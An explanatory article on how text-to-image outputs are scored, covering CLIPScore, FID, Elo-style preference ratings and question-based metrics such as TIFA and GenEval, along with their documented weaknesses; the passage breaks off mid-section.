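# Measuring whether generated images match what users want: CLIPScore, Pick-a-Pic and learned preference models

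## What does it mean for a generated image to match what the user wanted?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, from 2022, is the best-known early example, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 are among the strong ones of 2026. These models produce images much faster than people can look at them, so researchers and companies grade the output with automatic scores. CLIPScore estimates how well an image fits the words of its prompt. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series are preference models, which are neural networks trained on records of which of two images a person preferred. Developers use such scores to rank generators and, increasingly, to train them. In both cases the score replaces a person's judgment, but it is not obvious what the person would be judging.

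### From noise and a prompt to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the network receives real pictures with varying amounts of random noise added, along with their captions, and learns to estimate the noise. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes how Stable Diffusion generates an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). The program fills a grid with random noise, and the network removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt's vectors. A decoder then expands the finished grid, which is a compressed version of the picture, into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, introduced this compression because training directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time.

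This outline still holds in 2026, though the components have improved. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading systems now use transformers, the architecture behind language models, to do the denoising, and that recent ones often read the prompt with a full language model instead of the small text encoder used in early systems. It also reports that training on long captions makes a generator stronger overall but weaker on short prompts, which Zeng and colleagues address by having a language model write a longer version of the prompt first. Given "a bicycle leaning on a red door", the language model has to make up the street, the light and the kind of bicycle, so some of what the image shows comes from a guess about what the user would like.

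A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initialises it. If everything else is fixed, the picture changes only when the seed does. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) generated about 46 million images by running 22,512 prompts with 1,024 seeds each through two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures whatever the prompt, others produced borders, and the position and size of the main object depended largely on the seed. A classifier could identify which of the 1,024 seeds had produced an image from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy. The seed seems to have much less effect on what the picture shows, at least on average. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tried five seeds on two newer generators, FLUX-dev and Janus-Pro, and average content scores over more than a thousand prompts hardly changed. This suggests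 that the seed matters little when comparing generators over many prompts, but a user with one prompt still gets whatever layout the seed favours.

The guidance scale is the other setting that matters here. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had one network make two noise estimates at every step, one with the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) and one without it, and combined them:

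guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

If the estimate for one number in the grid is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without, then w = 0 leaves it at 0.5, while w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans, who worked with category labels such as dog breeds instead of sentences, found that more guidance improved individual images but reduced variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight goes from 3.5 to 7.5. Users seem not to mind this loss. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) recorded people's choices on a public image-making site and found that, with an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, images at a guidance scale of 9 usually beat images at 3. A person choosing between two pictures can see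 how vivid each one is, but not how much variety the setting has removed.

### Four senses of a good image

Suppose the owner of a repair shop types "a bicycle leaning on a red door". She wants a plain drawing she can cut into a stencil for the side of her van, but she doesn't think to say so. Here are four images she might get.

| Image | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| A smeared picture of a bicycle with broken spokes, leaning on a red door | Faithfulness to the words | Visual quality |
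| A sharp, flawless photograph of a red bicycle leaning on a white door | Visual quality | Faithfulness to the words |
| A bicycle with a basket of flowers against a red door, on a cobbled street in evening sun | What most people like | What this user had in mind |
| A bare outline of a bicycle against a flat red door | What this user had in mind | What most people like |

Prompt faithfulness is the easiest of the four to check, because we can compare the image with each detail in the prompt, such as whether there is a bicycle and a door, whether the door is red, and whether the bicycle leans on it. Visual quality can be judged without the prompt, since anyone can see that the spokes are broken. What most people like depends on both of these and on taste, such as a preference for warm light or rich colour, and we find it out by asking many people.

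The user's intent is harder to determine, since the prompt states only part of it. Kirstain and colleagues describe users as having an idea, possibly incomplete, and writing a prompt that may leave out details. An annotator who judges the image later doesn't know the user's idea or what the picture is for. The user may not have settled every detail either. The shop owner may have no preference about whether the door has a window until she sees one, in which case she had no intent on that point for an image to match.

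Existing scores cover the first three senses fairly directly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into scores of text-image alignment, aesthetics and quality, and human preference. None of these classes covers the intent of a particular user. The nearest thing to a score for that comes from Arena, a company whose website shows people two anonymous outputs for a prompt and has them choose the better one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines a preference score, a faithfulness score and a score that penalises unrequested additions. Additions are sometimes welcome, so a language model first labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. For example, adding a woman or some flowers to an Impressionist country road is a fair creative choice, but the same additions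 would spoil an image that the user had asked to be minimalist.

Two authors labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with it on 77.8% of prompts across the three labels, and on 89.5% when the only choice was strict or not strict. So a language model reads a prompt much as another reader would. But the people who wrote the prompts took no part in the check. This matters in the repair shop example, because every reader could agree on the label for her prompt without knowing about the van.

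### CLIP and vision-language models

To score faithfulness, a program has to compare a picture with a sentence. The usual tool has been OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They trained two networks together, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

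The training is contrastive, meaning the networks learn to tell right pairings from wrong ones. For each batch of N images and their N captions, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each batch held more than a billion false pairs.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the image of a bicycle at a red door has the vector (3, 4), the caption "a bicycle leaning on a red door" has (4, 3), and the caption "a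 bowl of soup" has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The bicycle caption scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the soup caption scores (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. CLIPScore is essentially this cosine on a different scale.

The training only requires a caption to fit its image better than the other captions in the batch do. If none of the others mentions a bicycle, an encoder can meet that requirement by detecting the bicycle, even if it ignores the colour of the door.

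A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so one can ask it whether the door in an image is red. A question-based metric turns a VLM's answers to such questions into a score. For example, Ban and colleagues' faithfulness score is the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that the VLM answers with yes. A VLM judge is a general VLM instructed to grade an image or choose between two.

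### From choices to ratings

People find it hard to say whether a picture deserves a 6 or a 7, and easier to say which of two they prefer. Much of the data in this field therefore consists of pairwise choices, and the standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a score and supposes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between scores:

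chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The competitors can be whole generators, as on a leaderboard, or single images, as in preference models.

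Elo ratings, which come from chess, are the same thing on another scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−(rating of A − rating of B)/400)

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The original chess method adjusts ratings after every game, so the result can depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks answers to scientific questions, avoids this by fitting Bradley–Terry to all votes at once, as Arena's language-model leaderboard does. It then repeats the fit on 100 random resamples of the votes to estimate how far off each rating might be.

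The formula converts the rating gains in announcements into expected win rates. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which means the new model should win about 61% of direct comparisons with the old one. Ban and colleagues raised an open generator, FLUX.2-dev, by 69 points, or about 60% wins, though given the margins of error on the two ratings, anything from 57% to 62% would be unsurprising. Very large leads are rare. In April 2026, GPT Image 2 was more than 240 points ahead of every other model, the largest gap in the leaderboard's history according to Duke University's *a new top banana* (2026). With a lead of that size, a model would still lose about one comparison in five.

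Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of competitors and voters that produced them. In late November 2026, Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image list in eleventh place with 1296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up. GPT Image 2.5 is first on a rival list, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1195. Seedream's higher score does not show that it is the better model. IT之家 also notes that the points reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. Nor does a rating show how preferences are spread among voters. A 64% win rate can arise because almost everyone slightly prefers A, or because 64% of voters always prefer A and the other 36% always prefer B. Both cases produce the same number, although B would serve a large minority better in the second.

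### Realism without the prompt

An older measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, involves neither votes nor prompts. It asks how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image in both sets into a vector. One then computes the mean vector m of each set and its covariance matrix C, which records how the entries vary together, and measures the gap:

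FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, Stable Diffusion 2.0 had an FID of 21.60 against real photographs with its best seed and 31.97 with its worst, on the same 10,000 prompts.

FID is calculated without any text, which is why Kirstain and colleagues call it "oblivious to the prompts". If ten thousand generated images were shuffled so that the person who asked for a bicycle received a horse, the FID would not change. It also describes a set of images, so it can't measure whether one image suits one person. And it measures resemblance to photographs, which is a poor goal for a user who wants a stencil. FID can even give a better score to the set of images that people like less.

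### Measuring and optimising

Developers use scores to measure and to optimise. To measure, they run several generators on the same prompts and compare the average scores. A score used to optimise is called a reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues list the ways developers use one: filtering training data by score, generating many images and keeping the highest-scoring ones, adjusting the starting noise until the score rises, or retraining the generator. Developers often use the same score for both purposes. Kirstain and colleagues, for example, used PickScore to rank generators and to select one image out of a hundred.

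An error in a score can matter more when selecting an image than when comparing generators. Suppose the score overrates evening sun. If two generators produce evening sun equally often, the error affects both about equally, and their ranking may well not change. But when the score is used to select one image from a hundred, the highest-scoring image is likely to be one that is overrated. The shop owner who selects her image this way will probably get the cobbled street, even if one of the other ninety-nine images was the outline she needed.

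## How does CLIPScore work, and what was it tested on?

CLIPScore began as a way to grade captions that programs write for photographs, which is the reverse of generating images from text. Until 2021, researchers mostly graded these captions against references, which are captions people have written for the same picture. BLEU and CIDEr count the words and phrases a caption shares with its references, and SPICE compares the objects and relations they mention. References are expensive to collect, and a correct caption in unexpected words scores badly on metrics that count shared words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed a reference-free metric that uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits the picture itself.

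### The formula

To score a caption, a program first puts the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, a prefix that slightly improved agreement with people's ratings. It then computes the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the text and the picture:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

Hessel and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and produces a vector of 512 numbers. The cosines they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the range to roughly 0 to 1, which is easier to read. The max is a precaution that turns negative cosines into 0, though they never observed any. A cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1, so CLIPScore is not a percentage.

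Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle leaning on a red door. Its cosine similarity is 0.30 with the caption "a bicycle outside a house" and 0.32 with "a bicycle leaning on a red door". The captions' CLIPScores are therefore 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75 and 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. The factor of 2.5 doesn't affect which caption scores higher, because multiplying every cosine by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

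The two scores don't show how far we can trust the difference between them, or which words caused it. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) address both problems in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*. They repeatedly hide random parts of the picture and random words of the caption, and recompute the score each time. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the score is, and a word is probably wrong if removing it tends to raise the score.

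When references exist, a variant called RefCLIPScore can use them. It takes the highest cosine between the caption and any reference, and combines this with the CLIPScore in a harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either number is low. The factor of 2.5 does affect the result here, because it brings the two numbers to a similar size before averaging. RefCLIPScore matters little for image generators, since the prompt is usually the only text available.

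### The tests on captions

The main test used Flickr8K-Expert, a set of about 17,000 ratings of 5,664 photograph-caption pairs. Raters scored each caption from 1 (unrelated to the photograph) to 4 (no errors). Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the metric puts any two rated pairs in the same order as the raters did. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel out. If there were no ties, a tau of 50 would mean the same order 75% of the time and the opposite order 25% of the time.

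CLIPScore scored 51.2, against 44.9 for SPICE and 43.9 for CIDEr. On Composite, a set of about 12,000 ratings of captions for photographs from three collections, it scored 53.8, against 40.3 for SPICE. Its lead over the best earlier metric, ViLBERTScore-F, was much smaller. ViLBERTScore-F scored 50.1 and 52.4, but it used four or five human captions per photograph as well as the picture, while CLIPScore needed no human captions. RefCLIPScore did best, with 53.0 and 55.4.

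Another test measured whether CLIPScore detects a single wrong noun. It used 32,000 photographs, each with a true caption and a copy of that caption with one noun swapped for a plausible alternative, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference caption and 90.6% with four. The test did not cover wrong colours, numbers or positions.

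The weakest result on ordinary photographs came from Pascal-50S, where people had chosen between two captions. When both captions were written by people and one was wrong, CLIPScore scored the majority's choice higher 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it did so only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (Hessel and colleagues first got 60.3% because they mistakenly used a smaller set of judgments, which they replaced in 2022.) Several reference-based metrics reached 64% or 65%, though the design favoured them somewhat because the annotators saw a reference caption instead of the photograph. The 56.5% result is still the most relevant to today's image generators. When two strong generators both draw a bicycle leaning on a red door, choosing between their images is more like choosing between two correct captions than spotting a wrong one.

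Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on captions that do more than describe an image. People found captions written in a given mood, such as "dramatic", more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80% of the time. On news captions, CLIPScore matched people's preferences 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, another reference-based metric. For a photograph of a dining room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to a caption that mentioned the dining room at *Elle Decor*, a magazine. The annotators preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture, but nothing in the photograph could show which caption was better.

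The photographs in all these tests might have been in CLIP's training data. To check whether this mattered, the researchers collected 250 of their own photographs, never posted online, and had two programs caption each one. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most of the human judges preferred in 86% of cases. However, the judges preferred one program's captions 81% of the time, so always choosing that program would have done almost as well.

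Later work showed that a caption's CLIPScore can rise while its grammar gets worse. *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions* (Kornblith, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied guidance, the technique from image generators, to a captioning model. Doubling the guidance scale from 1 to 2 raised the average CLIPScore from 0.775 to 0.808 and cut CIDEr from 126.1 to 78.6. Part of the drop in CIDEr doesn't reflect worse captions, because the reference captions are often vague and the new ones were more specific, with "station wagon" in place of "car". But CLIPScore was highest at a scale of 3, where the captions were clearly ungrammatical.

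### From captions to generated images

To score a generated image, we use the prompt in place of the caption. The formula stays the same, because the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order. But users of image generators compare different images for one prompt, whereas captioning tests often compare different captions for one photograph.

CLIP learned to match captions to images and images to captions, but the wrong images in a training batch mostly showed different subjects. Images generated from one prompt may all show a bicycle and a red door but differ in the light, the drawing style or the number of broken spokes. The 2021 tests included some clip art, screenshots and memes, but did not cover how flaws in generated images affect the score.

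Image researchers had begun using CLIP similarity, partly independently of CLIPScore. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared their generator with OpenAI's earlier DALL-E, using CLIP to pick the best of 256 DALL-E images for each prompt. They also defined their own "CLIP score" as 100 times the cosine from a different version of CLIP, and credited Radford and colleagues for it. They plotted this score against FID as they raised the guidance scale.

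A plot of CLIP score against FID has one point for each guidance setting. More guidance usually raises the CLIP score, but past some point it makes FID worse. If we compared two generators at a single setting each, one might have the higher CLIP score only because its developers had turned the guidance up. The full curve lets us compare them at the same FID, where the better generator has the higher CLIP score.

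The first of these plots gave a misleading result. Nichol and colleagues compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which nudges the image at every step towards a higher CLIP similarity. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more, but human raters judged that the images from classifier-free guidance matched the captions better. The gap was 82 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 62% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing images that exploit errors in CLIP.

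The plots spread anyway. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Imagen and called FID and CLIP score the key automated metrics, now citing Hessel and colleagues. Its curves covered up to 13 guidance weights, from 1 (no guidance, in the paper's notation) to 10. The paper also noted that CLIP is bad at counting, and added human ratings. Versions of Imagen with two different text encoders had similar CLIP and FID results on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, but raters preferred one of them in all 11 categories of a harder set of prompts. COCO's simple captions may partly explain this discrepancy.

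*SDXL* (2023), which introduced Stable Diffusion XL, has a similar plot for 10,000 COCO captions. The new model's CLIP score was only slightly higher than its predecessors' scores, although people clearly preferred its images. They may have preferred them for their visual quality, which a faithfulness score does not necessarily reflect. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) described choosing the guidance scale from these curves as common practice. It also warned that raising the CLIP score while making other metrics worse gives saturated, cartoonish images.

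A direct check of the borrowed metric came from Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. They took 1,000 COCO captions, generated an image for each with four models, and had three people rate how well every image matched its caption, from 1 to 5. They rated the original photographs too. Three of the five results are enough to show the problem:

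| Images | People's rating of the match | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |

CLIPScore gives the reverse of the human ranking. LAFITE probably scores high because its developers trained it with an objective based on CLIP. Stable Diffusion has a weaker link to CLIP. *TeTIm-Eval* (2022) points out that Stable Diffusion's training images came from a collection filtered with CLIP, and that DALL-E 2 uses CLIP as a component. Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was already saturated. If a generator from 2022 can outscore real photographs on their own captions, a higher average on those captions is poor evidence that a later generator follows prompts better.

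Researchers still report the CLIP score in 2026, usually beside other scores. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (June 2026) plots it against FID to compare ways of varying guidance during image generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The new method had higher CLIP scores at a similar FID. Because the method did not use the CLIP score to choose its settings, this improvement is more credible than LAFITE's. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (March 2026) uses the CLIP score and PickScore to detect problems that FID misses. For MeanFlow, a model that can make an image in a single step, the guidance setting with the best FID lowered both scores. In both papers, the CLIP score helps compare settings or models within one experiment, which is a less demanding use than confirming that an image matches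 its prompt.

### Why published values rarely compare

Papers scale CLIP scores differently, so a score of 0.78 in one paper and 31 in another may come from almost equal cosines (2.5 × 0.312 and 100 × 0.31). The scale can be hard to trace. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024), for example, gives the formula with a factor of 100 and attributes it to Hessel and colleagues, who used 2.5. Small differences in code can also change the scores. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, got slightly lower scores in one experiment because it left out a normalisation step that the original researchers had used.

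Rescaling cannot make scores from different CLIP models, often called backbones, comparable. *SDXL* used ViT-g/14, *Switti* (2024) used ViT-H/14, and *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) used ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution. These models were trained separately and can give different cosines for the same image and prompt. Hessel and colleagues warned that their factor of 2.5 applies only to ViT-B/32.

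Changing the backbone can improve CLIPScore somewhat, at least for captions. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, repeated the Flickr8K-Expert test with many CLIP models. ViT-B/32 had a tau of 51.5, close to the original result, and a much larger model from Apple had 56.6. However, scores from the larger model can't be compared with older CLIPScore numbers.

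Researchers also differ in the text they score. Some leave out "A photo depicts" and score only the prompt, as the formula in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* does. This is probably wise for image generators, because the prefix would describe the shop owner's stencil as a photograph. The average score also depends on which prompts are used, so a mean over COCO captions is not directly comparable with a mean over prompts from an art site. Comparisons are safest when one team has scored all the generators with the same code and prompts.

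CLIPScore can also miss the end of a long prompt. The text encoder in OpenAI's CLIP has room for 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scoring programs commonly cut off the rest. If a prompt first mentions a red door at the ninetieth token, that description has no effect on the score. The limit rarely mattered for COCO's one-sentence captions, but it can matter when a language model has expanded the user's prompt. Researchers can score the image against the user's short prompt, but this ignores most of the added detail. Scoring it against the expanded prompt treats the language model's guesses as the user's requests, and the end of the text may still be cut off.

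## What does CLIPScore miss, and do question-based metrics catch it?

The prompt "two red cubes left of a blue ball" is short enough for CLIP to process in full, but it specifies a number, two colours and a position as well as two kinds of object. An image of two blue cubes to the right of a red ball has the right objects, number and colours, but the colours are swapped and the position is reversed. Tests by several research teams show that CLIP often can't tell such an image from a correct one. Newer metrics therefore use a VLM to answer questions about the image, often one for each detail in the prompt.

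### Why one vector loses structure

CLIP turns the whole prompt into one vector before comparing it with the image. The simplest way would be to give each word a fixed vector and add the vectors together. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "two red cubes left of a blue ball" and "two blue cubes left of a red ball" would have the same vector, and therefore the same cosine similarity with every image. Researchers call such an encoder a bag of words, because it records which words occur but not how they fit together.

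CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that takes the position of each word into account, so two prompts with the same words in different orders get different vectors. The difference can be very small, though, because training does little to increase it. A training batch of internet captions rarely contains the same words in two different arrangements.

The image encoder adds to the problem because it produces its vector without access to the prompt, so it can't give extra weight to the ball's colour when the prompt specifies it. CLIPScore compares the prompt and the image only through the cosine of their vectors, which is a single number.

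### Same words, different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this weakness. Four experts assembled 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. The table gives the share of examples in which the scores matched the images and captions correctly.

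| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The middle column is the closest to grading generated images, where the prompt is fixed and the images differ. CLIP did worse than chance there. If CLIP gives the two captions almost the same vector, the image that scores higher with one caption usually also scores higher with the other. That image is wrong for one of the captions, so the example counts as a failure.

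Some of the examples are hard for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. These difficulties can't explain CLIP's result, because even if CLIP failed all of these examples and the two groups never overlapped, it would have chosen the right images in only about 15% of the rest.

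Four hundred examples are too few to separate one kind of mistake from another. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called ARO with more than 50,000 cases. In 23,937 of them, the model had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average for positions such as "behind" was only 56%. Another 28,748 cases swapped descriptions between objects, so that a crouched cat beside an open door became an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP got 62% of these right, while BLIP, another model of the time, got 88%, so the photographs contained the information needed to choose correctly.

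Yuksekgonul and colleagues also investigated why training had not corrected this. They scrambled the words of every caption in two standard collections and had the models match each scrambled caption to its image. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. CLIP is trained on essentially this task, so an encoder can do well in training while mostly ignoring word order.

The team then trained CLIP further, adding a rearranged copy of each caption as a wrong answer, along with images similar to the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on descriptions. Accuracy at picking the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions rose from 46% to 86%.

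A year later, *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the wrong caption in ARO and similar tests can often be identified without the image. For example, "The grass is eating the horse" is implausible whatever the photograph shows. The researchers used two language models, one to rate each caption's plausibility and the other its grammar, and selected the higher-rated caption without using the images. On 9 of 10 existing test tasks, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

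CLIP did badly even though this flaw made the tests easier than their designers had intended. NegCLIP's results are more doubtful, because it may have learned to reject odd sentences instead of comparing the caption with the picture. Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test with 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were fluent and plausible, people removed any that happened to be true, and a filter balanced the set so that the two text-only models had no advantage. For a picture of a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the wrong caption puts the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. Training with rearranged captions helped much less on this test than on the earlier ones, and the CLIP models still had trouble with how the parts of a scene relate to each other.

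### Counting, negation and written words

CLIPScore is also weak at counting. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared it with a program that detects and counts the objects in an image. On prompts that specified two, three or four of an object, the program's verdicts matched people's 22 percentage points more often than CLIPScore's did. This was despite a setup that favoured CLIPScore, using the CLIP model that agreed best with people and the best pass mark for each type of prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's scores with human ratings on eight types of prompt and also found the weakest match on prompts that specify a number.

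CLIP does even worse with negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP photographs with four descriptions each, only one of them true. On VOC2007, a standard photograph set, CLIP picked the true description 82% of the time when that description named things in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent. Guessing would give 25%.

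A result so far below chance makes sense if the word "not" hardly affects the text vector. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The true description is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the false ones is "This image does not include a dog". The false description would fit the photograph better because it mentions a dog. Similarly, for the prompt "a beach with no people", an image of a crowded beach could get a higher CLIPScore than an image of an empty beach. CLIP has had little chance to learn negation from its training captions. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions in this kind of training data contain a negation.

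Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A generated image that shows the prompt's words painted on a wall might therefore get a high CLIPScore without showing what they describe.

Newer encoders have not clearly narrowed these gaps. Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with up to seven times as many parameters and two newer encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2, and none handled negation better than the original. But further training on millions of captions with negations raised the share of successful searches by 10%. In January 2026, *Bi-MCQ* still described negation as unresolved for this family of models. A month later, *Not Just What's There* proposed adding a separate negation component to CLIP. A better encoder may therefore raise CLIPScore's average agreement with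 people, as it did for captions, without making the score reliable on prompts that depend on a "no", a number or a position.

### One question per detail

Question-based metrics check the image against individual details of the prompt, instead of comparing one vector for the image with one for the text. *TIFA* (2023) introduced the basic method. A language model writes questions about the prompt, along with the answers expected if the image matches it. A VLM then answers the questions from the image alone. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

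For "two red cubes left of a blue ball", the language model might write these six questions, all with the expected answer "yes":

1. Are there cubes?
2. Are there two cubes?
3. Are the cubes red?
4. Is there a ball?
5. Is the ball blue?
6. Are the cubes to the left of the ball?

If the image shows two red cubes to the right of a blue ball, the VLM should answer "no" only to the last question, giving a score of 5/6, or about 0.83. The failed question also identifies the mistake, which a CLIPScore doesn't do. *TIFA* included about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions, which showed that the generators of 2023 were good at common objects, animals and colours, but had trouble with positions and with combining several objects.

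Counting the answers separately can inflate the score. Suppose the image shows two red cubes to the left of a blue vase, and no ball. A VLM asked whether the ball is blue may well answer "yes" because the vase is blue. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), also from 2023, addresses this by recording which questions depend on others. For example, questions about the ball's colour or position depend on there being a ball. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in its benchmark, where a failed question automatically fails every question that depends on it.

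| Question | VLM's answer | Counted separately | Counted with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cubes? | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are there two cubes? | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are the cubes red? | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a ball? | No | 0 | 0 |
| Is the ball blue? | Yes, because of the vase | 1 | 0 (skipped) |
| Are the cubes left of the ball? | Yes, because of the vase | 1 | 0 (skipped) |
| Score | | 0.83 | 0.50 |

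VQAScore, from 2024, gives the VLM one question instead of a list: "Does this image show two red cubes left of a blue ball? Answer in one word, Yes or No." Before a VLM produces a word, it computes a probability for each possible word, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". If that is 0.8 for one image and 0.6 for another, the first ranks higher, even though the VLM would answer "Yes" to both.

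This method doesn't need a language model to write good questions. The VLM also processes the prompt and the image together, so it can connect "red" with the cubes in a way that two separately computed vectors can't. But a low score doesn't show which detail is wrong. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the probability can also depend on things unrelated to the prompt, including the race of the people in the image.

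### GenEval and its ageing detector

*GenEval*, the source of the counting result above, uses an object detector instead of a VLM. The detector draws a box around every object it recognises. A program then counts the boxes and compares their centres to tell which object is on the left. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose from a list of colour names. CLIP is much better suited to this task than to judging a whole prompt, because the picture contains only one object. An image passes only if every check succeeds.

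The detector recognises only the 80 kinds of everyday object labelled in COCO. Cubes are not among them, so *GenEval* could not check our prompt. *GenEval*'s own 553 prompts come from simple templates, such as a photo of one object above another.

In 2023 *GenEval* worked well on such prompts. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images and found that it agreed with people about whether an image was correct 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% overall and was slightly ahead on the easy prompts that asked for a single object or a colour. GenEval's object detector had trouble with overlapping objects, objects with holes, and simple drawings such as clip art, so it could misjudge the plain outline the shop owner wanted for her stencil.

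By 2025, *GenEval* had become one of the standard tests for new generators, and Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether it still agreed with people. They generated images for all 553 prompts with eight generators and had three people judge each image. Six of the eight are enough to show the trend:

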